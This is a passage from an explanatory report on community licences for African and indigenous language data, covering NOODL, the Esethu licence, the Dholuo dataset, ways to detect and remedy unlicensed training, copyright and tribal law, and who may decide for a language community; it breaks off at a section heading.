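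The licence sets different terms for users from "developing countries" and users from high-income countries. Tarkowski explains that it treats any country as developing if the World Bank does not class it as high-income. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, a summary by the Strathmore centre that helped write the licence, sets out the main terms. Users from developing countries may use, change and share the data for free, but they must credit its creators and put any adapted version under the same or a compatible licence. Users from high-income countries have the same duties and must also pay a royalty or provide some other benefit before they use the data.

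NOODL lets the dataset's provider decide what benefit to ask for. Okorie and Omino suggest money, access to computers, help from skilled people, or an equal part in future development. A university that has good researchers but no graphics processors could ask for computing time, which might be worth more to it than a small royalty.

The drawback is that a company can't tell from the licence what the data will cost, and a community has no going rate to compare an offer with. Tarkowski says the benefit-sharing framework is not fully developed and would be clearer with more examples. Okorie and Omino themselves recommend standard conditions for these exchanges.

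#### May a Kenyan company sell its product in Kenya?

Published explanations of NOODL conflict on what it allows. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may use the data commercially only outside Africa and other developing nations, and that they essentially cannot sell the resulting products to members of their own community. CIPIT's summary also limits these users' commercial use to markets outside the developing world.

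Tarkowski, who examined the licence with help from its drafters, finds no general restriction on commercial use. In his reading, the enforceable difference between users is that those in high-income countries must provide a benefit.

If the drafters' explanation is right, NOODL could hurt the people it is meant to help. A Nairobi start-up could sell a speech app to Kenyans living in London but not to customers in Nairobi. Okorie and Omino seem to want to spare communities from paying for products built from their own language data, but the rule would also stop local companies from selling to them. Tarkowski's reading avoids this problem and fits the licence's purpose better. A start-up would still be safer getting written confirmation from the dataset's provider before selling anything.

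Smaller uncertainties remain about who qualifies. CIPIT defines a recipient in a developing country as someone who is both a citizen and a resident of one, while Okorie and Omino refer to users "in or from" Africa and developing nations. A Kenyan student in Toronto would qualify under the second description but not the first. It is also unclear whether a US company could avoid the benefit clause by downloading the data through a subsidiary in Nairobi.

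#### Models and breaches

The licence's share-alike condition applies to "adapted material", which CIPIT summarises as material derived from the dataset and modified in a way that requires the provider's permission. An edited or translated version of the data would normally qualify. A trained model qualifies only if training on the data required permission, which is a legal question the licence alone cannot settle. The Papa Reo licence, by contrast, explicitly mentions derived models.

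A user who breaks NOODL's terms loses the right to use the data but can regain it by correcting the violation within 30 days. The licence also ends for users in a country that joins the high-income class, but users there have five years to comply before they become liable for infringement.

#### The split sheet

Many people may help make a speech dataset, and listing all of them every time someone uses it is impractical. NOODL's drafters therefore offer a form, the African Dataset Creation Split Sheet. At the start of a project, the contributors use it to record what each of them will do and the percentage they agree each should get. Later users can then see whom to credit, and the provider knows how to divide any money received.

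The Dholuo dataset below has 26,091 recordings by 59 speakers. If a company paid $10,000, equal shares would give each speaker about $169. Payment by recording would come to about 38 cents each, or $383 for someone who made 1,000 recordings. Under either method, the people who checked the recordings would get nothing unless the sheet includes a share for them.

The form should prevent some disputes, since people usually find it easier to agree on percentages before there is any money. But it records individual contributions, while the case for data sovereignty is based on collective rights. Dholuo has at least 4.2 million speakers. If all the money goes to the 59 who made recordings, the language community as a whole does not share in it. Under NOODL, data providers can instead ask for something everyone can use, such as a free translation tool.

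### The Dholuo dataset

Dholuo is the language of the Luo people of western Kenya and northern Tanzania. Mozilla chose Dholuo speakers for a trial in which a community would help create its own licence, according to Maseno University, where a workshop for the trial took place. Community representatives learned how different licences work and settled on NOODL.

*DhoNam* (Mozilla Data Collective, 2025) describes the resulting dataset, which contains 51 hours of speech by adults reading sentences from a screen. They recorded the sentences on smartphones in October and November 2025, and the topics include farming, health care, news and robotics. Seven people reviewed the recordings, and the university's AI centre released the dataset on 20 December 2025 through Mozilla Data Collective, a website for sharing data. No speaker was 60 or older, so the dataset has no elders' speech of the kind that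 Te Hiku Media prioritises.

The information sheet published with the data is less strict than the licence. CIPIT's summary of the licence says that users from rich countries must provide a benefit before they begin. The sheet says only that they are "encouraged" to form partnerships that bring benefits, and suggests scholarships, translation software or support for projects that create jobs. It specifies no amount or minimum, so a company's lawyer could argue that the provider has asked for nothing in particular and the company owes nothing.

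In other respects the terms on the website are stricter than NOODL. Users may not reshare the dataset, which NOODL normally allows. They also may not try to identify the speakers, clone their voices or train models that imitate them. But the sheet lists training for speech synthesis as an intended use. A synthetic voice normally sounds like the people whose recordings trained it, so anyone planning to make one would have to ask how to satisfy both terms.

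Inconsistencies like these can arise when people combine a new licence with a website's standard restrictions, and they don't mean that the community chose badly. The centre could correct them by editing a page, but a developer who wants to respect the community's wishes currently has to guess what some of those wishes are.

### Esethu: Africa and everywhere else

Tarkowski reports that, during the consultation, people from the South African company Lelapa AI argued that NOODL should separate Africa from the rest of the world, because there are also large differences in power among developing countries. Lelapa then wrote the Esethu licence, which is inspired by NOODL but treats use in Africa differently from use elsewhere. Fees from users go towards improving the dataset, for example through more recordings or better transcripts.

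This gives an outside company a clearer idea of what it is paying for than NOODL's open-ended benefit does. It also gives the people in charge of the dataset a way to keep it growing after the first grant ends. Okorie and Omino share this concern, describing two Kenyan researchers whose funder expects their project to support itself eventually. Fees can sustain a dataset only if outside companies want the data enough to pay.

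Under the Esethu licence, a volunteer group in Papua New Guinea or Bolivia counts as an outsider, just as Microsoft does, even though the group has more in common with the communities the licence protects. This geographical rule is simple, but it can be as blunt as NOODL's.

The best-known dataset under Esethu is ViXSD, a collection of speech in isiXhosa, one of South Africa's official languages.

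### One dataset, three applicants

Suppose a Nairobi start-up, a US company and a Chinese company each want to train a commercial recogniser on a Kenyan university's speech dataset. The table shows the terms that would apply to each company under three licences, assuming the university adds none of its own.

| | CC BY | NOODL | Esethu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nairobi start-up | May use and sell; must give credit | No benefit owed; must give credit and share adapted data alike. Explanations conflict on whether it may sell in Kenya | Gets the terms for use in Africa |
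| US company | Same as the start-up | Must first provide the benefit the university asks for; must also give credit and share adapted data alike | Gets the terms for use outside Africa, with fees going back into the dataset |
| Chinese company | Same as the start-up | Same as the start-up while China is below the high-income class | Same as the US company |

CC BY is the simplest to apply because the university doesn't need to know who is using the data. The two large companies get different terms under NOODL but the same terms under Esethu.

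The Chinese company's position depends on how the World Bank classifies China's income. China was not in the high-income class when Tarkowski wrote in April 2026, and he counts this among NOODL's weaknesses because some of the largest AI companies are Chinese. The World Bank revises its classes every July, and China has been close to the threshold. If China were reclassified in, say, July 2027, the five-year grace period would still protect a Chinese company that already had the data from liability until July 2032.

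National income is also a poor guide to who needs protection. Te Hiku Media serves a poor rural area, but New Zealand is a high-income country. If the station wanted the Kenyan dataset, NOODL would require it to provide a benefit, while some of China's richest companies would owe nothing. The university could ask for something trivial, or for advice the station would gladly give anyway, but the licence would still wrongly treat the station as the more powerful party.

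A test based on the user's size might work better than one based on geography. Meta's licence for its Llama models requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request permission. A similar threshold for data could cover the largest US and Chinese companies without affecting Te Hiku Media or the volunteers in Papua New Guinea. The threshold would have to be lower to cover a well-funded start-up, and somebody would have to check the user numbers. Okorie and Omino accept that geography is only one option and suggest that different sectors, such as health and agriculture, may need different terms.

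### Access by agreement

A community can also negotiate with each applicant instead of using a public licence. Radio New Zealand, the national public broadcaster, reached an agreement with Te Hiku Media in 2024. A negotiated agreement can be much more specific than a public licence, since both sides know who will use the material and why. It also takes more work, and it is better suited to an organisation that deals with a few institutions than to one that hopes hundreds of researchers will use its data.

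Websites can take over some of that work. Mozilla Data Collective hosts more than 470 datasets and lets each uploader use an existing licence or write new terms. Uploaders can limit who downloads the data and ask for payment, recognition or something else in exchange. The site checks users' identities and has them enter a legally binding contract. People who share data this way call it managed access.

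In May 2026 the Mozilla Foundation (2026) announced that the site was becoming an independent organisation in the UK. It also introduced a feature that requires people to request access to a dataset, and said a payment system would follow. Together, these changes could make NOODL much easier to administer. A centre like Maseno's could see where an applicant is based, ask for a benefit and release the dataset only after receiving it, instead of relying on users to read the licence and get in touch.

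Letting everybody write their own terms can also produce contradictory ones. Mozilla Data Collective's *ddd-kenya-luhya-70hrs-asr* (2026) offers 70 hours of recordings in Luhya, another Kenyan language, under a CC BY label, which would normally let anyone use and share the data, even commercially. But its other terms limit the recordings to research and forbid sharing them without written permission from the company that collected them. A developer who read only the label could break those terms without knowing it.

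### Is a conditional licence still open?

Some supporters of open data objected to NOODL from the start. Tarkowski reports that they feared it would enclose the commons, or restrict access to something everyone had been free to use. He rejects this because anyone can still get the data and the licence keeps familiar open conditions such as attribution and share-alike.

The disagreement is partly about the word "open". Okorie and Omino consider a licence open if it permits some access and use, even when certain users have extra obligations. That definition is broad enough that a dataset for sale could meet it. The usual definitions in the open-data and open-source movements require the same freedom for everyone, including companies and foreigners. NOODL does not offer that, so "conditional" describes it more accurately. This doesn't make the licence wrong, because a community has no duty to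 meet someone else's definition.

Supporters of openness have added conditions before. Free-software programmers wrote the Affero licence after they realised that companies could run modified free software as an online service without sharing their changes. Tarkowski uses this history to present NOODL as another correction to an unforeseen problem. The comparison holds only in part, because the Affero licence imposes the same duty on everyone who runs such a service, while NOODL's distinctive feature is that it imposes different duties on different users.

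The practical objection to community licences is that they require more effort from developers. A developer can download CC BY data in 30 languages in an afternoon, but would first have to talk to all 30 communities if each wanted a different benefit. Tarkowski replies that the extra effort is intentional, since a company that has to write to the Luo community can no longer treat it as an anonymous source of raw material. He also notes that NOODL's creators do not necessarily want the licence to be used everywhere.

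But negotiating is hardest for users with the fewest staff. NOODL puts Google in the same category as a doctoral student in Spain who wants to build a free dictionary, although Google can afford to send a lawyer to 30 meetings and the student may give up after the second. Standard benefits would help a good deal. For instance, a provider could ask students and non-profit groups in rich countries only for a copy of their results, and negotiate only with companies.

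A third difficulty arises when developers combine data under different licences. CC BY-SA requires adapted data to stay under CC BY-SA or a licence that Creative Commons accepts as compatible, while NOODL requires NOODL or a similar licence. Someone who merged CC BY-SA and NOODL data and published the result probably could not obey both licences. This could affect African researchers more than large companies, because researchers often publish their merged datasets while companies tend to keep theirs private.

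Okorie and Omino concede that another licence adds to the confusion. They want clearer guidance and tools that check whether licences are compatible, but argue that confusion doesn't justify leaving an unfair situation unchanged. In their workshops, Okorie found that many people were using open licences without fully understanding them, so these licences are less simple in practice than their supporters suggest.

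Omino responds to the charge of enclosure by arguing that the communities want to share but find that openness in its present form harms them. In *The NOODL license* she describes African developers as "relegated to data collectors" while people with more resources build the tools. A conditional licence makes more data available if a community would otherwise have kept its recordings private, but less if a project would otherwise have chosen CC BY. Whether NOODL encloses anything therefore depends on what its users would have done without it, and nobody has yet asked enough of them to know.

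### Who uses these licences?

Listings on Mozilla Data Collective show that more than one project had adopted NOODL by April 2026, when Tarkowski described it as a licence applied to a single dataset, the Dholuo one. The Institute of African Digital Humanities released *Basaa-ALCAM-MultimodalDataset* (Mozilla Data Collective, 2025) under NOODL on 1 December 2025, almost three weeks before the Dholuo data appeared. The site lists at least nine NOODL datasets, counting two versions of one collection once, which is less than 2% of the datasets it hosts.

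The same institute released the other eight datasets, in languages of Cameroon such as Bamun and Bulu. Most are small. One has 2,154 lines of literary text in Mada with French translations, according to Mozilla Data Collective, and another has four and a half hours of Bamun speech. At least one, *Bamun-French Parallel Corpus* (Mozilla Data Collective, 2025), adds a restriction that NOODL lacks. Its users must agree to use it only for research and scientific purposes, which rules out both the Nairobi start-up and the US company.

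Two institutions in two countries account for all nine datasets, so NOODL has spread only a little further than Tarkowski says. His report, which the Mozilla Foundation commissioned, is sympathetic to the project. We also can't tell from a count of datasets whether the licence works. To judge that, we would need the providers to publish how many people in high-income countries had asked for the data, what they had offered and how many had given up.

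For Dholuo, a company also has free alternatives. Mozilla Data Collective's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0* includes 120 hours of recordings in the language under CC0, although volunteers have validated only 30 of those hours. Google has released a collection called WAXAL under CC BY. According to Google Research's *WAXAL*, it has about 1,846 hours of transcribed speech for speech recognition across languages including Dholuo. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* emphasises that the African partners own the data they collected, but CC BY lets anyone train on it if they credit the partners.

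These alternatives limit what the Luo community can ask for. A company will offer no more for the Maseno recordings than their improvement over the free ones is worth, which may be little unless they contain dialects or subjects that the free ones lack. A community whose language has no free recordings is in a much stronger position, but only until someone else releases some.

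## Can a community enforce its terms after a model has been trained?

A community can't enforce a licence clause until somebody notices that a developer has broken it. Suppose a tribe in the United States keeps 300 hours of elders' interviews on a password-protected site. A contractor with a login copies them, a company in California trains a speech recogniser on the copies, and the company publishes the model's weights. The tribe would have to discover the copying, prove it, find a law that the company has broken, and persuade a court to order a useful remedy.

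### Discovering the breach

A tribe's only evidence that a company trained on its recordings might be that the company's speech recogniser works surprisingly well in the tribe's language. This is weak evidence, since the model could have learned from a missionary's tapes, a public radio station or a related language. Developers rarely list their sources, and OpenAI did not name any websites when it described Whisper's training audio.

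Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the official template, large developers must list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content, but this list will rarely include a small language's one good website. The European Commission's guidelines cite a model trained only to transcribe speech as an example of one these rules don't cover, so a company that made only a speech recogniser would not have to publish a summary.

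For *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) worked with three disability organisations that were each preparing a set of 400 photographs for AI training. The organisations adapted Creative Commons clauses to state which uses they would allow, but concerns about monitoring and enforcement remained. A language programme with one linguist is in much the same position, because it has nobody to test every new model.

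### Proving that the model trained on the recordings

If the company has published the weights, the tribe can test whether the model was trained on its recordings. A speech recogniser assigns a probability to each possible transcript of a recording, and it tends to assign higher probabilities to the correct transcripts of recordings it trained on. Researchers call a test based on this difference membership inference. But a model also assigns high probabilities to anything common or easy, such as a greeting or a well-known prayer. The tester therefore needs comparable recordings that the model cannot have trained on, such as unreleased interviews with the same elders.

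Suppose the test flags 80% of the recordings that the company used and 5% of those it did not. In an archive of 1,000 unused recordings, the test would flag about 50. If it flags 200, the best estimate is that the company used about 200, because 80% of 200 plus 5% of the other 800 comes to 200. But about 40 of the flagged recordings would be false alarms, so the result is stronger evidence that the company used the archive than that it used any particular recording. Real tests are often much less accurate. On large language models, which are trained on most of their text only once or a few times, they have often done little better than guessing.

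A community can build a cleaner test into its data before sharing it. It writes 100 equally odd but correct sentences, picks one at random to include in the shared files, and keeps the other 99 private. A model that never trained on the shared sentence would have a 1% chance of giving it the highest probability of the 100, and a one in a million chance of doing the same for three separate sets. However, a sentence that appears only once usually affects a model too little to detect. The community would have to repeat it many times, and developers routinely remove duplicates. Some elders might also object to invented sentences in an archive of their speech.

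These tests need the model's probabilities, which a company that keeps its weights private may not reveal. The tribe would then have only the model's outputs, which sometimes contain traces of the training data. For example, some of Te Hiku Media's transcripts had spaces after the commas in long numbers. If an outside model wrote Māori numbers the same way, the tribe would have reason to suspect that it was trained on those transcripts.

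A model can evidently train on a text and almost never repeat it, so the absence of verbatim outputs proves very little about whether the text was used. In the copyright case that news publishers brought against OpenAI, the company's expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Yet OpenAI was defending its pretraining on news articles as lawful rather than denying it.

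The developer's own records are much better proof, and a court can order the company to produce them. But a lawsuit reaches that stage only if the tribe has enough evidence to start it and owns something the law protects.

### Who owns an elder's interview?

Melissa Omino explains in *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data* that copyright in a recording usually belongs to whoever made it. Nobody can hold copyright in a language, because copyright protects particular works, not the vocabulary and grammar used to make them. A story that elders learned from their grandparents typically has no identifiable author, or its author died too long ago for copyright to still apply. In some countries speakers have separate rights in their words or performances, but these also belong to individuals rather than to the community.

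Te Hiku Media made its own broadcasts, so it probably owns the copyright in most of them. If a university linguist taped a tribe's elders in 1975, the linguist or the university probably owns the copyright in the tapes and could license them to an AI company over the tribe's objections. In 2022 the council of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe banished the Lakota Language Consortium, a non-profit that had recorded elders and had copyrighted teaching materials in their language. Banishment let the council keep the organisation's staff off the reservation but did not give the tribe the copyright.

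A community can avoid the problem by making the recordings itself or by getting a written transfer of copyright before an outsider starts recording. The problem is much harder to fix afterwards, especially if the recorder has died or the university has already licensed the tapes.

### Does copyright apply to training?

Copyright is territorial, so if a company copies Māori broadcasts in California, American law decides whether the copying was legal. American law allows some unlicensed copying as fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied and the effect on its market. They are more sympathetic to a "transformative" use, which does something new with the material.

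As of 5 November 2026, US courts had not settled whether AI training is fair use (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). Two California judges ruled on the question in June 2025, but both rulings depended on the facts before them (EconoTimes, *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*). In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the plaintiffs lost largely because they presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books.

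The first appeals court to rule on the question decided against the AI company. Ross Intelligence had used thousands of headnotes (short summaries of points of law) from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service to train a rival legal search engine. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit rejected Ross's fair use defence, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports.

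The Ross case resembles the imaginary tribe's. Thomson Reuters had refused Ross a licence, and argued that Ross then acted in bad faith by getting the material through another company, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*.

If other courts follow the ruling, Te Hiku Media could argue that an outsider's speech recogniser trained on its broadcasts competes with its own transcription tool. A tribe that keeps its recordings out of every market might find it harder to show a loss that a court can measure, even though it has done the most to protect its data.

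The ruling may not extend that far. The judges stressed that the case did not concern generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Their decisions also bind federal courts in only three states and the US Virgin Islands. It's debatable whether a speech recogniser is more like a search engine or a chatbot.

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) also criticises how the court applied the merger doctrine, under which nobody can own a phrase if there are very few ways to express the same idea. The doctrine matters for collections of short sentences. A volunteer who translates "I have red trousers" makes few creative choices, so the copyright in that sentence may be weak or non-existent.

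The next major decision will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, whose court is outside the Third Circuit. His case combines about a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI, including those by the Authors Guild and The New York Times. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide the fair use question without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

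The law professor Matthew Sag argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that training is highly transformative and that licensing content at internet scale is impossible. The scale argument is persuasive for billions of web pages but much less so for a single archive, since a developer who wants Te Hiku Media's recordings can contact the organization directly. Sag also argues that individual rights are a poor fit for speculative collective harms. He is discussing the fear that AI output will flood the market for human writing, but a company could make the same argument against a community that says training has harmed it collectively.

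Some copyright laws allow text and data mining, the use of software to find patterns in large amounts of material. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine, for research, anything they can lawfully access, and contracts can't override this right. Other users may mine material unless the rights holder has opted out, in a machine-readable form if the material is online. The publisher of a Sámi magazine in Finland can therefore opt out for its own articles, but no Sámi institution can opt out for the whole language.

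Singapore's exception also covers commercial users, and contracts cannot override it. A ban on AI training in a community's licence may therefore have no effect there. But Singapore also requires lawful access, so a community can still protect its data with a password.

### Privacy and contract

A recognisable voice is personal data, so a speaker might have a privacy claim even if somebody else owns the recording. EU law gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances. Choksi and colleagues note that people cannot currently transfer this right to a trust that would act for all of them. The right also excludes the dead, including many of the speakers whom archives value most.

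A contract claim is simpler, but it can be brought against fewer people. If the contractor in the example had promised not to share the interviews, the tribe could sue the contractor. The company that trained the model made no such promise, but it could still be liable if the tribe proved that the company knew the interviews were confidential.

### How far does a tribe's own law reach?

Federally recognised tribes have their own governments and often their own courts. They can restrict data collection on their reservations but not beyond them, Michael Running Wolf told Context, and companies are not legally obliged to compensate communities for their data or let them see it.

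Even on a reservation, a tribe's power over outsiders is limited. In *Montana v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that tribes generally cannot regulate non-members on land that non-members own. It made exceptions for people who have entered into contracts or similar relationships with the tribe, and for conduct that threatens the tribe's political integrity, economic security, health or welfare.

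A researcher who signs an agreement to record elders probably falls under the exception for contracts. The California company has no relationship with the tribe and copied the data elsewhere. The tribe could argue that losing control of its language falls under the exception for threats to its welfare, but courts have interpreted that exception narrowly.

Traci Morris, director of the Tribal Nations Policy Institute, uses "tribal digital sovereignty" to mean a tribe's governance of its data, models, code, contracts and data centres, according to Tallgrass Institute's *From Tribal Digital Sovereignty to Values-Aligned Due Diligence*. Contracts are probably the most useful of these against outsiders. A tribe can require everyone who records, stores or transcribes its language to accept tribal law and the tribal court's jurisdiction in advance. This would give the tribe a much better case against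 the contractor, but not against a company that later received the files.

### The Treaty of Waitangi and the UN Declaration

The Treaty of Waitangi, which Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840, promises Māori authority over their taonga, or treasures. In 1986 the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates claims against the Crown, found that the Māori language is a taonga that the Crown must protect. The finding strengthens the argument that Māori should have a say over the language as a whole, which copyright cannot give them.

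The Treaty of Waitangi binds the Crown, not OpenAI, and New Zealand's courts mainly enforce it through statutes that refer to it. Most of the Waitangi Tribunal's recommendations are not binding. In 2011 the Tribunal proposed a commission to hear objections to commercial uses of Māori works and knowledge, but no government had set one up by the time OpenAI released Whisper in 2022.

The Treaty is more useful for influencing what the state does with Māori material it holds, such as parliamentary debates. Māori could use the Treaty to press the government for a say in how it releases this material, though this would not affect copies developers already have.

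The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, is more specific about culture. Article 31 recognises indigenous peoples' right to control their cultural heritage, including oral traditions, and their intellectual property over it. Under Article 11, states should provide redress for cultural and intellectual property taken without free, prior and informed consent. This is close to the tribe's complaint, and it recognises a collective right.

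The Declaration is not a treaty, however, and it is addressed mainly to states. A community can't sue a company for breaching it. In 2021 Canada passed a law that requires the federal government to make its laws consistent with the Declaration, which may eventually give First Nations a right they could use in court. Miole and Park (2026), of the United Nations University, argue in an opinion piece in the *UN Chronicle* that AI policies must treat indigenous data sovereignty as a legal requirement and give indigenous peoples a decision-making role in AI governance. Few countries have passed anything like what they propose.

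### What could a court order?

The usual remedy for copyright infringement is money. US law allows damages of between $750 and $30,000 per work, or more if the infringement was deliberate, without proof of actual loss. But an owner generally cannot claim these damages if the infringement began before the work was registered with the US Copyright Office, and few communities register every interview. The owner would then have to prove a loss, often by showing what a licence would have cost, and a tribe that never sells licences has no price to cite.

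The largest payment so far, the settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, would not have helped the community either. It was worth $1.5 billion and was approved in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). It covered pirated books that had a standard book number and a US copyright registration. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not have to destroy any models.

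A tribe that opposes commercial use may care more about stopping the model than about money. A precedent outside copyright is the US Federal Trade Commission's 2021 order that Everalbum, a photo app company, delete its face recognition models. Everalbum had built them with users' photos after misleading users about how it used the technology. The order was practical because Everalbum had the models and could delete them.

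It is unclear whether a trained model counts as a copy of its training data under copyright law. In November 2025, a London judge held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store the pictures it had learned from and so were not an infringing copy. The same month, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised. Both were first-instance rulings, based on different laws and evidence. If the Munich approach prevails, a community would have the best chance with recordings or texts that a model can reproduce almost exactly. In any case, an order to take down the California company's weights would not recall copies that other people have already downloaded.

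### Why the recordings can't simply be deleted

A trained model doesn't keep its recordings in separate files. Training adjusts all or most of the weights by a small amount, many times over. In the simplest form of training, each step is:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η × g(w(t), B(t))

Here w(t) is the weights at step t, B(t) is the batch of examples used in that step, g is the direction of weight change that would increase the error on those examples, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose an elder's interview appears in step 1,000. It changes the weights, and every later step starts from those changed weights, including steps that use only English recordings. Subtracting the change made in step 1,000 would therefore not produce the model the company would have had without the interview.

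The sure way to get that model is to train again without the interview. For a large model, this can cost millions of dollars. A developer could reduce the cost by dividing the data into, say, 20 parts and training a separate model on each. After a deletion request, it would retrain only one of the 20. But each model would learn from only a twentieth of the data, a serious loss for a language with little data to begin with.

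Researchers have developed methods, called machine unlearning, that take less computation than retraining a model from scratch without the unwanted material. A typical method trains the existing model a little further so that it gives that material low probabilities. This can stop the model from reproducing a text, but some trace may remain, and a modest amount of further training can sometimes bring the material back. The ideal check is to compare the result with a model retrained from scratch, but that requires the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid.

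Unlearning elders' interviews may also make a model worse at transcribing other elders, including those who want to use it. Removing one archive would not necessarily remove the model's knowledge of the language, because it may have learned the language from many other sources. A community needs to decide whether it wants particular recordings removed or wants the model to stop using its language altogether, because each requires a different order.

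Removing what a model learned from a community's recordings is much simpler if the developer prepares for it. The developer can leave a general model's weights unchanged and train a small additional set of weights, called an adapter, on the recordings. When the agreement ends, the developer deletes the adapter. This can protect a community that negotiates before training, but the community must still trust the developer to delete every copy.

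### Keeping the model on the community's server

A community that builds its own model can avoid much of this enforcement problem by keeping the weights private. Users of a speech recognition model, for example, send audio to the community's server and receive a transcript. The community can check who its users are, see how much they use the service and, without first winning a lawsuit, cut off anyone who breaks the terms. If it instead licenses a model for download, it can act only after discovering a breach, when the user already has the file.

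Someone can still collect the model's transcripts to train a rival model, which Te Hiku Media's terms forbid. Limiting how much audio each customer can transcribe makes such a ban easier to enforce. If the limit is ten hours a day, one customer needs 100 days to collect 1,000 hours of transcripts. Someone with ten false identities needs only ten days, so the limit works only if the community checks customers' identities.

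A server has drawbacks too. Somebody has to pay for it and keep it secure, people with poor internet connections may not be able to use it, and users have to send their voices to somebody else's computer. Te Hiku Media's pronunciation app avoids this last problem by running on the user's phone, but a determined person might extract the model from it. That risk seems reasonable for a pronunciation tutor but would be harder to justify for a model that could reproduce restricted stories.

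### Binding rules and declarations

Few binding rules give a language community rights over a trained model. The EU's rules on disclosure and opting out are binding, but only copyright holders can opt out. A World Intellectual Property Organization treaty adopted in 2024 mentions indigenous peoples and would require patent applicants to disclose the source of certain genetic resources and associated traditional knowledge, but it does not cover language recordings used to train AI.

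The US government has sided with AI companies on fair use, the main legal question. Its brief is among 20 that OpenAI cites in its defense, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The brief isn't law, so Judge Stein can reject its argument.

UNESCO, the UN's culture and education agency, supports community control of language data but can't impose it on companies. The consultation draft of its *Global Roadmap for Multilingualism in the Digital Era* (2025) calls for communities to manage the collection, storage, access and use of their data, and for policymakers to formally protect data sovereignty. It also calls for academic researchers to have access to language data, provided they respect the community's decisions. The roadmap is a voluntary strategy for governments and others, and developers who ignore it face no penalty.

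In 2026 UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre, launched a programme on data commons, in which a community decides collectively who may use its data and how the benefits return to it. The GovLab's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons* explains that five or six indigenous-led teams will receive six months of workshops and mentoring, then present their proposals to possible funders. The programme does not create the commons itself. Applications closed on 14 August. Demand is probably much greater than six places, since an earlier challenge on data commons, not limited to indigenous projects, attracted more than 175 submissions.

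Microsoft is also a defendant in the OpenAI litigation, where it argues that training on copyrighted work without permission is fair use. That argument concerns work already online, so it does not formally contradict Microsoft's efforts to help communities govern the data they still hold. But if the argument succeeds, a commons will have to rely more on controlling access to its data than on the terms it attaches.

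## Who has the right to decide for a language?

A person or committee has to say yes or no on a community's behalf, whether the community protects its recordings with a licence, a contract or a password. Te Hiku Media answers to five tribes. The administrators of a WhatsApp group review the data for Hula, and a university centre decides what to release for Basque, but none of the three could ask every speaker.

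### The candidates

An elected body such as a tribal council can make rules and sign contracts, and voters can remove it. But many of those voters may not speak the language, and speakers who live elsewhere have no vote. A school board, broadcaster or university centre often knows the language better, though speakers rarely elect it. People who made recordings of the language know what is in them and often own the copyright.

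Individual speakers have a strong claim over their own voices and a much weaker one over anybody else's. Speakers abroad may want the tools most, because they have fewer people to talk to, yet they are the easiest to leave out of the decision. In practice, whoever pays for a project may decide, and *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) points out that indigenous people are less likely to start language technology projects or control their budgets.

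On a panel in June 2025, Melissa Omino, who helped write NOODL, distinguished two groups that people tend to merge: the language community, which has preserved a language, and the data community, the African developers who turn it into datasets (transcribed in Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems*, 2025). She wants the language community to say what benefit it should get. The communities she has consulted mostly want something lasting that everyone can use, which royalties would not provide. She also thinks the developers deserve recognition for their work.

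Her distinction means a local developer doesn't automatically speak for the language. Deshni Govender, a South African lawyer on the same panel, said extraction often happens within countries, "under the guise of the open collaboration concept". For example, a university in Nairobi could extract language data from a village much as a Californian company would.

The distinction doesn't explain how a language community of four million people reaches a decision. Researchers often recruit a few trusted members to represent the rest. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) mentions this practice and warns technologists not to assume that a language community is simple or that its needs are obvious.

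### What speakers say when asked

For *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (2023), Mager and colleagues interviewed community leaders, teachers and language activists about automatic translation of their languages. They concluded that researchers need to include speakers and community members, though to different degrees. The interviews are good evidence of what people active in language work think, but weaker evidence of the views of someone who only wants to read a letter from the hospital.

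*What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (Al Kautsar, Susanto et al., 2025) surveyed native speakers across Indonesia, which has more than 700 local languages. Respondents most wanted to overcome language barriers, particularly through translation and finding information. They were enthusiastic about better technology but worried about privacy, bias and the use of public data to train AI. An authority that refused every tool would therefore ignore much of what these speakers want, as would a company that scraped their data without telling them.

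Asking a community how its recordings may be used can change a dataset a great deal. *The Zeno's Paradox of \`Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) quotes researchers who recorded 24 hours of Kanien'kéha, the Mohawk language. Community members told them that using the voices of speakers who had died would be inappropriate, which left 3.46 hours from one person. Te Hiku Media, by contrast, gives priority in its tests to the speech of elders born before 1930, so an outsider could not have inferred either community's wishes from the other's.

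### The Lakota recordings

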